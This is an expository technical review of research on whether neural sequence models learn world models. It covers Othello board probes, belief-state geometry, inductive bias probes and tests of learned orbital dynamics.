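Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT cannot track the board by updating it after every move, as a programmer would, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers for successive updates. It has to work out the current board from the whole list of moves more or less in parallel.

It seems to do so with many small rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a neuron that earlier researchers had found in the second layer. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often right, since a disc on A4 may have captured the discs beside it. But the capture could have run along another line and left B4 and C4 unchanged, so other neurons must sometimes outweigh this one. Neurons in later layers detect patterns that make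 a particular move legal, and interventions on these neurons confirmed that the network uses them. The 2025 study searches for such rules automatically by training decision trees to predict each neuron's activity from the board.

The network may not always need a complete board. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the probe's board first became fully correct with the layer where the predicted moves did. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. When few squares are empty, it may be enough to apply a rule such as checking whether a square is surrounded by the opponent's discs. Edits to the board still worked in these late positions, leaving 0.11 errors instead of 1.99, so the network probably combines the board with shortcuts.

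Any parallel computation of a board looks like many local checks when examined one neuron at a time, and an ordinary computer program for finding legal moves also runs as a long series of such checks. Some people therefore go too far when they take the local rules as evidence against a world model. A better objection is that separately learned rules can have gaps. The seriousness of those gaps has to be judged from the network's behaviour, and the random-game network's compression score of 0.98 suggests that they are small. The evidence supports the claim that this network tracks the board, but not that it has learned Othello's capture rule in a form that applies anywhere on the board.

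### Beliefs about a hidden state

In Othello, the moves reveal the state exactly. With a hidden Markov model, the best a predictor can do is keep a belief state. Shai and colleagues used probes to look for belief states in transformers.

Zero-One-Random, the process that cycles through a 0, a 1 and a coin flip, gives a simple example of the update. Before seeing any symbols, an observer gives each position a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first symbol is a 1. It came either from the position that always emits 1, with weight 1/3 × 1, or from the coin flip, with weight 1/3 × 1/2. In the first case the coin flip is next, and in the second the 0 is next. Dividing the weights 1/3 and 1/6 by their total gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin flip is next and 1/3 that the 0 is next. The observer repeats these steps for each further symbol.

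| Symbols seen | 0 is due | 1 is due | Coin flip is due | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The three probabilities in a belief add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The belief after 01 is at one corner, and the belief after 10 is at the middle of the opposite side. They are far apart even though they give the same next-token predictions.

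Distance in the triangle has a meaning. The probability of any future is an average over the hidden states, weighted by the belief:

Pr(future | past) = Σₛ η(s) · Pr(future | s),

where η(s) is the belief's probability for state s. Pasts with nearby beliefs therefore give similar predictions for the whole future, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) notes. As with causal states, even a network trained only on the next token has a reason to keep pasts apart when their futures differ.

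Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3, the process with three hidden states for which beliefs about the current state form a fractal. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) describes the data as sequences ten symbols long. A linear regression from the last layer's 64 activations to the true beliefs reproduced the fractal, including on inputs not used to fit the regression. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle of possible beliefs, so the method does not produce a fractal from just any data.

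Mess3's beliefs can be calculated from the next-token probabilities by a linear formula, so any network that predicts the next token well would pass the regression test. The random-random-XOR process is a better test because many of its 36 belief states share the same next-token probabilities. For that process, distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² of 0.95) and matched differences in next-token probabilities much less well (0.31). The regression failed on each layer alone and worked only on the activations of all layers together. The failure at the last layer makes sense, because that layer needs only the next-token probabilities.

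These experiments did not edit the network, so they show that the beliefs are present but not that the network uses them. Perfect prediction also does not require this geometry. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that predicts random-random-XOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for beliefs in six ordinary language models. Each prompt contained 20,000 letters (such as "F Q V F Q") generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models, so the language model had to infer the process from the prompt. At the best layer, linear probes recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, while shuffled or random beliefs gave extremely low scores.

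Another control in the same study shows that those figures overstate the finding. For three of the four families of processes, probes still scored surprisingly well when each letter in the prompt was random or depended only on the letter before it. But for most processes, probes scored even higher when the prompt came from the full process, which supports the claim.

Balcells and colleagues also edited the activations at the last ten positions to match the beliefs implied by a different history. Edits in the final third of the layers moved the models' predictions towards those implied by the new belief, but inserting a random belief did not. However, a belief determines the next-token probabilities, so the part of the edit that encoded those probabilities could have changed the output by itself. It remains unresolved whether the models use the rest of the belief for later predictions.

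### Structure that the loss does not require

Belief states at least help a network predict. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found structure that does nothing to improve the fit. They trained networks to memorize a graph one edge at a time, with each example giving a node and one of its neighbours. The network represents each node u by a list of numbers Φ(u), its embedding, and could store the edges in either of two ways:

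- **As a lookup table**, where the score for v as a neighbour of u is Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v). The embeddings can be random, because the matrix W lists the edges.
- **As a geometry**, where the score is Φ(u)ᵀ Φ(v). The embeddings themselves now have to reflect the graph, and nodes a few steps apart end up close together.

Both fit the data, but transformers and Mamba models learned a geometry. In a large path-star graph, the embedding of the last node on each arm was closest to that of the first node on the same arm, although the two never appeared together in training. This helps explain how the network found paths to unfamiliar goals in the path-star task.

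The researchers tested several explanations. The networks had room for a lookup table, and small ones learned it when the researchers froze their embeddings. The table was also no harder to find, since in small graphs it formed within two steps of gradient descent, while the geometry took about 100. In a simpler two-layer model, gradient descent on the usual loss strengthens the graph's broadest patterns most, which partly explains the geometry. So the way training lowers the loss can favour a geometry even when the minimum does not, which is another case of inductive bias. The evidence comes from artificial graphs, and the cause in full transformers is still unclear.

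### When probes and behaviour disagree

If a model passes the behavioural tests and a probe fails, the probe may have been trained to find the wrong thing. In a network that almost never predicted an illegal move, the linear probe for black and white was wrong on a fifth of the squares. Before concluding that the state is missing, it is worth trying other codings of the state, probing all the layers together, and using a nonlinear probe with its controls.

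When a probe succeeds but behaviour fails, one possible reason is that the probe's score makes it seem more accurate than it is. The best result for the championship Othello network, an error rate of 9.4% per square, means about six wrong squares on an average board. This makes it less surprising that the network's games failed after a few detours. Even the random-game network's 1.7% error rate means about one wrong square per board.

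Another possibility is that the probe and the behavioural test used different inputs. The taxi model's probe score of 0.99 came from ordinary routes, while its failures came on long, unusual ones. Running the probe on the failures helps to settle this. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) probed a model on trials where it had chosen the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. In one setting, a probe of the last layer picked the right answer on 74% of those trials, compared with 2% by chance, so the model had the information but failed to use it.

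Probe results also need a baseline. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a small Qwen3 model answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions in a balanced yes-or-no test, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe of its activations got 89.8% right. In a related comparison, the probe scored 0.962 on a scale where chance is 0.5, but a version that used only the proposed answer reached 0.817. Most of the probe's advantage over chance therefore didn't depend on solving the problem, and only the remaining 0.145 is evidence that the model had computed something its answers didn't show.

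## Testing what the model learns from a few new examples

A probe can read a state from a network's activations even if the network makes little use of that state when it learns something new. Fine-tuning directly tests how much the network uses it. The weight-decay experiments showed that a model with lower loss can do worse after fine-tuning, but they didn't identify which structure the better models had learned. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for one particular state space, called an inductive bias probe although it doesn't use activations. The test trains copies of a model on small artificial datasets and compares the copies' predictions.

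### Why a few examples are informative

Suppose a learner sees the labels of some inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to predict the rest. If every labelling were equally likely, an unseen input would have the label 1 in half of the labellings that fit the examples, so any prediction would be right half the time. This is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged over all possible functions, no learning algorithm beats another on unseen inputs. A learner that beats chance on some functions must do worse than chance on others, and its inductive bias determines which.

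A world model narrows the choice of functions. It assigns each input x a state φ(x), and a labelling is consistent with it if the label depends only on the state, so that y = g(φ(x)) for some function g. Four inputs have 16 possible binary labellings, but if the inputs fall into two states, only 4 are consistent with the world model. Vafa and colleagues argue that a model that has learned the state space should tend to produce consistent labellings.

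The test has four steps:

1. Postulate a state space and work out the state of each input.
2. Give every state a random label and use these to label a small set of inputs. Repeat this to make many datasets.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each dataset.
4. Have every copy label the same unseen inputs, and compare its predictions for pairs of inputs.

The test compares predictions with each other because there may be no correct answer to compare them with. If a small dataset has no example from some state, either label for that state is consistent with the world model, as long as all inputs in that state get the same one.

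### The two scores

Write m_D(x) for the prediction of the copy trained on dataset D. The scores are averages over datasets and pairs of inputs:

R-IB = Pr[ m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

D-IB = Pr[ m_D(x) ≠ m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

R-IB measures whether the model makes the same prediction for inputs in the same state, and D-IB measures whether it makes different predictions for inputs in different states.

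A simple example is a walk along a line, where the state is the walker's current position. The walker starts at position 1, and each R moves it up by one and each L moves it down by one. The dataset contains two labelled walks, RRL (which ends at position 2) and RR (which ends at position 3). A bad learner ignores the position and gives each new walk the label of the example with the same last move. The table shows this learner's predictions for four new walks under each possible labelling of positions 2 and 3.

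| Walk | Position | Labels 0, 0 | Labels 0, 1 | Labels 1, 0 | Labels 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| RRRLL | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| RRRL | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| RLRR | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two walks that end at position 2 get the same prediction under two of the four labellings, and so do the two that end at position 3. R-IB is therefore 0.5. Four pairs of walks end at different positions. In two of these pairs, both walks have the same last move, so they always get the same prediction. In the other two, the walks get different predictions under half of the labellings. D-IB is therefore 0.25.

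Even a perfect learner has a D-IB of only 0.5 here, because two states with random labels have the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale their scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The natural way to do this is to use 2 × R-IB − 1 and 2 × D-IB, which gives:

| Learner | R-IB | D-IB | Rescaled R-IB | Rescaled D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the position | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
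| Always answers 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flips a coin for each walk | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses the last move | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

Either score alone is easy to game. A learner that always gives the same answer has a perfect R-IB, and one that guesses at random has a perfect D-IB. The rescaled scores of any mixture of these two strategies add up to 1, so a model shows sensitivity to the state only if its sum is above 1. (The sum minus 1 is twice the difference between how often predictions agree within a state and how often they agree across states.)

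### States and labels that vary continuously

Exact agreement is too strict when labels are real numbers. The general version of the test measures how well the prediction for one input can be guessed from the prediction for another:

Î(x, x′) = −min_h E_D[ ℓ( h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′) ) ],

where ℓ is a loss, such as squared error, and h is a simple function chosen to make the guess as good as possible. Higher values mean that the two predictions go together more closely across datasets.

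To find out how closely they should go together, Vafa and colleagues use an oracle, a learner that receives the true states and fits the best allowed function of them to each dataset. Its predictions give a reference value I*(x, x′) for each pair. Suppose the labels are a · φ(x), where the weights a are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the oracle recovers them exactly. With squared error and no adjustment by h,

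I*(x, x′) = −E[ (a · φ(x) − a · φ(x′))² ] = −|φ(x) − φ(x′)|²,

so the oracle's predictions are more alike the closer the two states are.

The final step is to sort the pairs into bins by I* and plot the average Î in each bin. The plot works like a calibration curve. If the model extrapolates as the oracle does, its curve lies on the 45-degree line, while a flat curve means that its predictions are no more alike for similar states than for very different ones. With binary labels and no restriction on g, I* takes only two values, one for pairs in the same state and one for all other pairs, so the curve reduces to two points, which correspond to R-IB and D-IB. The researchers used the general version to test a model of planetary orbits.

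### Results on the lattice and Othello

The "lattice" is the same walk along a line, with an added token for staying put. Vafa and colleagues varied the number of positions from two to five and generated walks of 100 moves, choosing each move at random from the legal ones. The position is always 1 plus the number of R's minus the number of L's, because illegal moves never occur.

They trained five kinds of network on next-token prediction: two older recurrent designs (RNN and LSTM), a transformer, and the more recent recurrent models Mamba and Mamba-2. All five did almost perfectly on the next-token test, with legal top predictions 100% of the time on the five-position lattice and at least 99.2% of the time in Othello. For each network, the researchers then made 100 datasets of 100 labelled examples, fine-tuned a copy on each, and compared predictions on 2,000 unseen inputs. They did the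 same with untrained networks, which started from random weights. The rescaled scores were:

| Network | Lattice R-IB, untrained | Lattice R-IB, pretrained | Lattice D-IB, untrained | Lattice D-IB, pretrained | Othello R-IB, pretrained | Othello D-IB, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 | 0.574 | 0.749 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.456 | 0.782 | 0.718 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
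| Transformer | 0.268 | 0.483 | 0.742 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.260 | 0.571 | 0.771 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 | 0.617 | 0.785 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |

The lattice result is the clearer of the two. With five positions, 100 examples almost certainly include every position, so a learner that uses the position has enough information. If the rescaling is the one above, the pretrained transformer gave two walks the same label 74% of the time when they ended at the same position and 66% of the time when they didn't. A perfect learner would score 100% and 50%. Before pretraining, both figures were about 63%, so pretraining helped only slightly. The LSTM did much better, at 89% and 54%. All the networks scored well with very few positions and worse as the number grew. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes the same pattern across the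 study, with success on the simplest examples and a rapid decline on more complex ones.

In Othello, the transformer's R-IB was 0.703 with pretraining and 0.708 without it. The pretrained network predicted legal moves almost perfectly, but it was no more likely to treat two routes to the same board alike. Another version of the paper used Othello models whose top predictions were legal only about 90% of the time. In that version, the transformer without pretraining scored higher on both measures, with an R-IB of 0.714 against 0.668 and a D-IB of 0.840 against 0.593.

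The choice of inputs may explain why an untrained network does surprisingly well. Two games that reach the same board have always filled the same squares, so a learner could get a high R-IB by tracking which squares are filled, without knowing the colours of the discs. Anticipating this, Vafa and colleagues picked one board that many ten-move openings reach and used only legal reorderings of its moves, which gave them 210 openings. These all fill the same squares, so the shortcut can't be used to distinguish them. But the test also included the shorter sequences within those openings, 2,100 inputs in all, and the shortcut still works on many of these because they fill different squares. Comparing only boards with the same squares filled but different colours would be a better test. The inputs also stop at the tenth move, so the scores don't cover the middle or end of a game.

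### Whether the scores predict transfer

If the scores measure something useful, models with better scores should learn new board tasks more easily. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello models to judge whether there were more black or white discs ("majority tiles"), whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half ("board balance"), and whether Black had more along the edges ("edge balance"). They summarized each model's inductive bias by the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and reported correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between this ratio and performance. They concluded that models with better inductive bias transfer better.

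The published numbers don't support that conclusion. The paper gives the correlations without their signs, and a calculation from its scores reproduces their sizes but shows that a higher ratio went with worse performance. The untrained RNN has a large effect on the result. Its D-IB is so close to 1, as random guessing would make it, that its ratio is about 23, while no pretrained model's is above 3.2. But the direction is the same among the five pretrained models alone:

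| Network | Ratio after pretraining | Majority tiles, untrained | Majority tiles, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 3.1 | 75.5% | 79.2% |
| Mamba | 2.5 | 81.6% | 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 2.1 | 82.1% | 97.0% |
| Transformer | 1.9 | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| LSTM | 1.4 | 78.6% | 90.1% |

Five models are too few to establish that a high ratio is harmful, and much of the pattern comes from the RNN. The safer conclusion is that the study gives no evidence that the ratio predicts transfer. Pretraining did help every network on all three tasks. The transformer's error on majority tiles fell from 24.6% to 4.4%, although its R-IB had not improved. Pretraining had evidently taught it something useful about the board that R-IB did not measure.

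### Grouping states by their legal next moves

If the models don't extrapolate from the true state, they may use a coarser one. Vafa and colleagues propose that the models group states that have the same legal next moves. On the five-position lattice, this would give three groups: position 1, where L is illegal; position 5, where R is illegal; and the three positions between them. In Othello, many different boards have the same legal next moves.

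To test this, they split D-IB into one score for pairs of states with the same legal moves and another for pairs with different legal moves. A model that used only the coarse groups would score 0 on the pairs with the same legal moves.

| Network | Lattice, same moves | Lattice, different moves | Othello, same moves | Othello, different moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.740 | 0.844 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
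| LSTM | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.626 | 0.710 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.764 | 0.933 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.778 | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

Every network separated states less well when their legal moves were the same. But none of the scores is near 0, so the networks also used distinctions that don't affect the next move. The gap could also arise because states with the same legal moves are similar in other ways. On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 are closer together than most other pairs, so a model that treated nearby positions alike would show a similar pattern. Othello boards with the same legal moves probably also share other features, such as how many discs they hold.

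Vafa and colleagues got more direct evidence by fine-tuning the models to predict every square of the board, then checking whether the predicted board was right and whether it allowed the right moves. Mamba models often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves exactly right, as if they had recovered just enough of the board to play. Some random errors would also leave the legal moves unchanged, so a comparison with randomly damaged boards would strengthen this evidence.

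*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains why training might produce such a bias. It traces the training signal for a feature at a given position to three sources. The direct signal comes from predicting the next token at that position. Pre-caching comes from later positions, which can use what the network stored at the earlier one. Circuit sharing arises because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at one position also runs at the others.

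They trained an Othello transformer, fitted linear probes for the board, and then repeated the training with the same random seed and data. At each step they measured how far each source pushed the network towards its final representation of each square. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the total push, where a positive number means the source helped.

| Source | Squares that affect the legal next moves | Squares that don't |
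|---|---|---|
| Direct signal | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct signal doesn't clearly help the network learn squares that don't affect the next move, but the network still learns them through the other two sources. Probes read these squares less accurately than the others at every layer, and the difference grows with depth. This supports a milder version of the diagnosis, that the network represents the whole board but does so better for the parts that matter for the next move.

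### Dependence on the fine-tuning and the labels

The scores change a good deal with the number of labelled examples. For the Othello transformer and RNN they were:

| Examples | Transformer R-IB | Transformer D-IB | RNN R-IB | RNN D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.862 | 0.363 | 0.815 | 0.384 |
| 50 | 0.721 | 0.610 | 0.701 | 0.695 |
| 100 | 0.703 | 0.624 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| 500 | 0.578 | 0.853 | 0.475 | 0.930 |

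With 10 examples, the models probably gave most inputs the same answer, which raises R-IB and lowers D-IB. With more examples, their predictions varied more. The ranking also changed, with the transformer scoring the highest R-IB of the five networks at 10 examples and Mamba the highest at 500. A single pair of scores is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the fine-tuning setup. The length of fine-tuning mattered much less. In the version of the paper with the less accurate Othello models, the transformer's R-IB stayed between 0.665 and 0.735 and its D-IB between 0.583 and 0.620 across four different numbers of training steps.

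The random labels are a more basic problem in Othello. A learner that knows the board perfectly but assumes that similar boards have similar labels will give an unlabelled board the label of the closest one it has seen. This is sensible for most real tasks, but D-IB counts it as a failure to distinguish states. The general version of the test can avoid this by restricting the oracle to smooth functions. The binary version treats every function of the board as equally natural, although the tasks people care about, such as counting discs, are rarely arbitrary. This could be why the pretrained transformer did so well on majority tiles despite its unimpressive scores. The objection hardly applies to the lattice, where the examples cover every position.

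### Absent or hard to reach

A model may contain the state and still fail to use it after fine-tuning. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021) found that the features a language model uses after fine-tuning depend on how easy they are to extract compared with the alternatives. The model may therefore use an easy feature instead of a harder one, even if a probe can decode the harder one. A low R-IB could mean that the state is absent, or only that some surface feature, such as the last move, was easier to extract.

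Othello models contain more information about the game than the inductive bias probe detects. The earlier probes of the board are evidence of this, and so is *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), which found that linear probes could accurately separate legal from illegal moves. The probes could also distinguish three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap a disc, and moving out of turn.

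Vafa and colleagues have a reasonable answer to this. Many quantities may be decodable from the same activations, and an ordinary probe can't tell which of them the model will rely on when it learns a new task. Ordinary probes also depend on how researchers code the state, as with the "mine" and "yours" labels, whereas R-IB and D-IB depend only on whether two inputs have the same state. A state that fine-tuning can't reach is also of little use to someone who plans to fine-tune the model. These points support using their probe to test how a model adapts, but they don't establish that it tests whether the model has the state.

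Fine-tuning can also change what it is supposed to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tested networks that predict physical simulations, both by fine-tuning the whole network and by fitting a linear probe to the frozen network. In a simulated supernova, which the networks forecast poorly, the probe's estimates of internal energy had a correlation of 0.21 with the true values. After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71, apparently because the network had learned the quantity during the test. The two methods nearly agreed on a simulation of turbulent gas, with correlations of 0.83 for the probe and 0.81 for fine-tuning. In the orbit experiment, they report the opposite error, in which fine-tuning destroyed information the network already had.

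Comparison with untrained networks in the lattice and Othello experiments guards against false success, since anything a network can learn from the labelled examples alone should raise the untrained networks' scores too. It doesn't show whether information was lost during fine-tuning. To check for that, researchers could freeze the pretrained network and train only a linear readout on the same small datasets. If the readout gave a much higher R-IB and D-IB than full fine-tuning, the pretrained network had the state in an accessible form and fine-tuning failed to use it. If both methods scored badly, a probe trained on many more examples could show whether the state was there in a form too hard to learn from a few. Where the test allows it, putting the examples in a language model's prompt also avoids the problem, because its weights stay the same.

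## Testing learned dynamics: planetary orbits

Vafa and colleagues also applied their fine-tuning test to planets orbiting a star, where the state varies continuously and the rule is an equation of motion. In the 17th century Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict them. Newton later derived the ellipses from a force law that also covers many other kinds of motion. A network that predicts orbits well might have learned the force law, the ellipses, or neither.

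### The orbit model and its force predictions

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each. The stars had between 0.5 and 5 times the sun's mass, and the orbits had semi-major axes (half the ellipse's longest diameter) of 0.3 to 42 astronomical units (AU, the Earth's average distance from the sun). Each training sequence lists the bodies' x and y coordinates every week in half of the sequences and every six months in the rest. The researchers divided each coordinate's 100 AU range into 7,000 bins, each of which is a token. A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 20 billion of these tokens, predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999.

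They then tested the model for Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The inductive bias probe gave a poor result. The model made similar predictions for orbits with very different states and different predictions for orbits with similar states. It also did badly when the researchers fine-tuned it to predict the force on the planets of our own solar system, with 1% of the true forces as labels.

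Finally, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in a larger set of systems and used symbolic regression to look for the law behind its predictions. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026), in *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, describe how PySR, the program used here, does this. It builds formulas from a chosen set of operators, repeatedly varies them, tunes their constants, and keeps the best formula it has found at each level of complexity. Vafa and colleagues gave it the true values of m₁, m₂ and r, and allowed addition, multiplication, inverses, exponentials, sines and cosines. They ran it on five random samples of 1,000 predictions, which they called galaxies:

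| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

An oracle given the true state produced Newton's law in all five samples. The researchers concluded that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

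### What a nonsensical formula can show

The five formulas all come from one fine-tuned model and one set of test systems. A simpler explanation for them is that the model's predictions don't follow any simple formula in m₁, m₂ and r. The search would still return a formula, and which one it returned would depend on chance features of the sample.

The formulas suggest that this happened. If m₁ is the planet's mass, as the word order implies, it is never more than 0.001 times the sun's. The second formula is then constant to five decimal places. In the fourth, 1/m₁ ranges from a thousand to ten million, so the sine goes through more than a million cycles. Neither looks like a law that a network could be applying. The formulas show that the predictions were poor, but little about what the model was doing instead. Running the same search on shuffled predictions would show what kinds of formula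 it returns for noise.

The choice of operators also affects how strange a wrong formula looks. Internò and colleagues allowed only basic arithmetic and required consistent physical units. For a simulation of turbulent gas, they found that internal energy was about 1.48 times pressure, close to the true factor of 1.5. For the supernova that their networks forecast poorly, the search returned 0.35 − 0.06/(P + 0.2), where P is pressure. This formula is wrong, but much less obviously absurd than a cosine of a cosine, so they also tested each formula on simulations with unfamiliar settings.

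A formula that fits perfectly can be wrong too. Gallo and colleagues measure how well data can separate two candidate laws f and g by

D(f, g) = average of |f(x) − g(x)|² over the states x that the system visits.

If D is zero, observations of those states cannot distinguish the laws. If D is small, the number of observations needed grows in proportion to 1/D. On a circular orbit of radius R, for example, gravity is as strong everywhere as a spring whose pull is kr, provided that k = Gm₂/R³. The two forces differ on an elongated orbit, because at a distance of 1.2R gravity has fallen to 69% of its strength at R while the spring's pull has risen to 120%. In one of Gallo and colleagues' experiments, on a simple model of the atmosphere, equations that contained none of the true terms reached a held-out R² of 1.00 on two of five trajectories. Vafa and colleagues' simulations included many elongated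 orbits, so they avoid this problem.

### Whether the path reveals the force

A more serious problem is that the model may not have had enough information to predict the force. Dividing the force on a planet by its mass gives its acceleration, Gm₂/r², which doesn't depend on the planet's own mass. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes, with the same example, that a planet's mass instead affects the motion of other bodies. But Vafa and colleagues left out the forces between planets and treated the star's movement as negligible. A heavy planet and a light one therefore follow the same path and produce the same sequence.

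This matters a great deal for the force-strength test, whose target depends on both masses. The planets' masses were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ times the sun's, so two identical paths could have forces that differ by a factor of 10,000. Even a predictor that knew Newton's law and the star's mass exactly could explain at most about 22% of the variance in the force. (The limit is the square of the planets' average mass divided by the average of their squared masses, which for this distribution is 2/ln 10⁴.)

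The paper's appendix describes a partial remedy, which was to add two labelled observations from every test system to the fine-tuning data. A single label is enough in principle, because if the force is F₀ at distance r₀, it is F₀(r₀/r)² at any other distance r in the same system. But the label isn't part of the input when the model makes its prediction. To use it, the model would have to recognize the system by its orbit and recall a number stored in its weights during fine-tuning. The task therefore tests memory of an arbitrary number for each of 1,000 systems, as well as knowledge of the inverse-square law.

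The oracle had a much easier task because it received the masses directly and predicted each force from the two labelled states most similar to the test state. Symbolic regression found Newton's law in the oracle's output because the output was accurate, even though the oracle contained only examples and no law of gravity. The oracle's success therefore doesn't show that a model could work out the force from the path alone.

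The missing mass does not excuse everything. A model that used Newton's law without knowing the planet's mass should still have predicted forces proportional to m₂/r², and none of the five formulas has that form. Vafa and colleagues also report three results that the missing mass cannot explain:

- **Scaled force vectors.** In the test on our own solar system, the researchers divided all the forces in a sequence by the largest one, which cancels both masses. The target is then an arrow towards the sun with length (r_min/r)², where r_min is the smallest distance in the sequence. For the Earth this length never drops below 0.93, so the target is little more than the direction of the sun. The predictions were still poor, although the model had only about ten labelled points per planet at most.
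- **Two bodies of similar mass.** Here the masses do affect the paths. The ratio of the bodies' distances from their common centre reveals the ratio of their masses, and the size and period of the orbit reveal the total. A newly trained model again did badly, and symbolic regression returned m₁/exp(r). The orbits were very slow, however. Two bodies with a combined mass of 0.01 suns and a semi-major axis of 20 AU take about 900 years to complete one, whereas 500 weekly observations cover less than ten.
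- **Forces given in the prompt.** The researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full path of a planet and ten of the forces, without saying that they were forces. In the sample prompt, the outcome is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ at the point (−26.06, −7.01), from which the inverse-square law gives 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ at (−20.28, −15.66). Most of the models' predictions were poor. These models date from 2025, so the result says little about current ones.

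Together, the results are good evidence that the fine-tuned transformer did not apply Newton's law, even when the input gave it enough information to do so. They are weaker evidence about what the network had learned before fine-tuning.

Internò and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment with a linear probe on the frozen network. The probe recovered a force inversely proportional to the square of the distance, including on systems outside the training distribution. During full fine-tuning, the deeper layers changed drastically. They lost information about speed and distance, which vary along an orbit, and relied on constants such as mass. Across the study, correlations with the true quantities were above 0.90 in successful probes and as low as 0.05 after adaptation.

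The choice of target may have caused some of this damage. When most of the variation in force comes from differences between systems, identifying the system reduces the fine-tuning loss more than tracking the planet's distance does. But the probe's success doesn't show that the network uses force to predict the next position. For a given star, force is a function of position, so a probe may be able to read the force from a network that represents position well.

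### Coordinates, noise and context length

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for causes in the design of the original model, starting with its tokens. They are a different group from the one that introduced the saturation regime. Two neighbouring bins represent almost the same position, but the transformer starts with an unrelated random embedding for each and has to learn that they are close. In the model that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe of these embeddings recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. Points on a circular orbit formed four fuzzy clouds, one for each quadrant.

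In smaller experiments on sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the probe's error followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. Fewer bins therefore give a better map, but they also make each prediction coarser.

Later layers can correct a poor map in the embeddings, so Liu and colleagues go too far in calling the poor map a "deal breaker" for learning gravity. The original model's excellent predictions suggest that its later layers did correct the map, and Internò and colleagues found the force deeper in their version of the network.

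The bins create another difficulty that Liu and colleagues don't discuss. A planet 20 AU from a star like the sun departs from a straight line by only about 0.000036 AU in a week, roughly 1/400 of a bin. Even with six months between observations, the departure is less than two bins. The force on such a planet is therefore almost impossible to infer from a few neighbouring tokens, so a model has to use a long stretch of the path.

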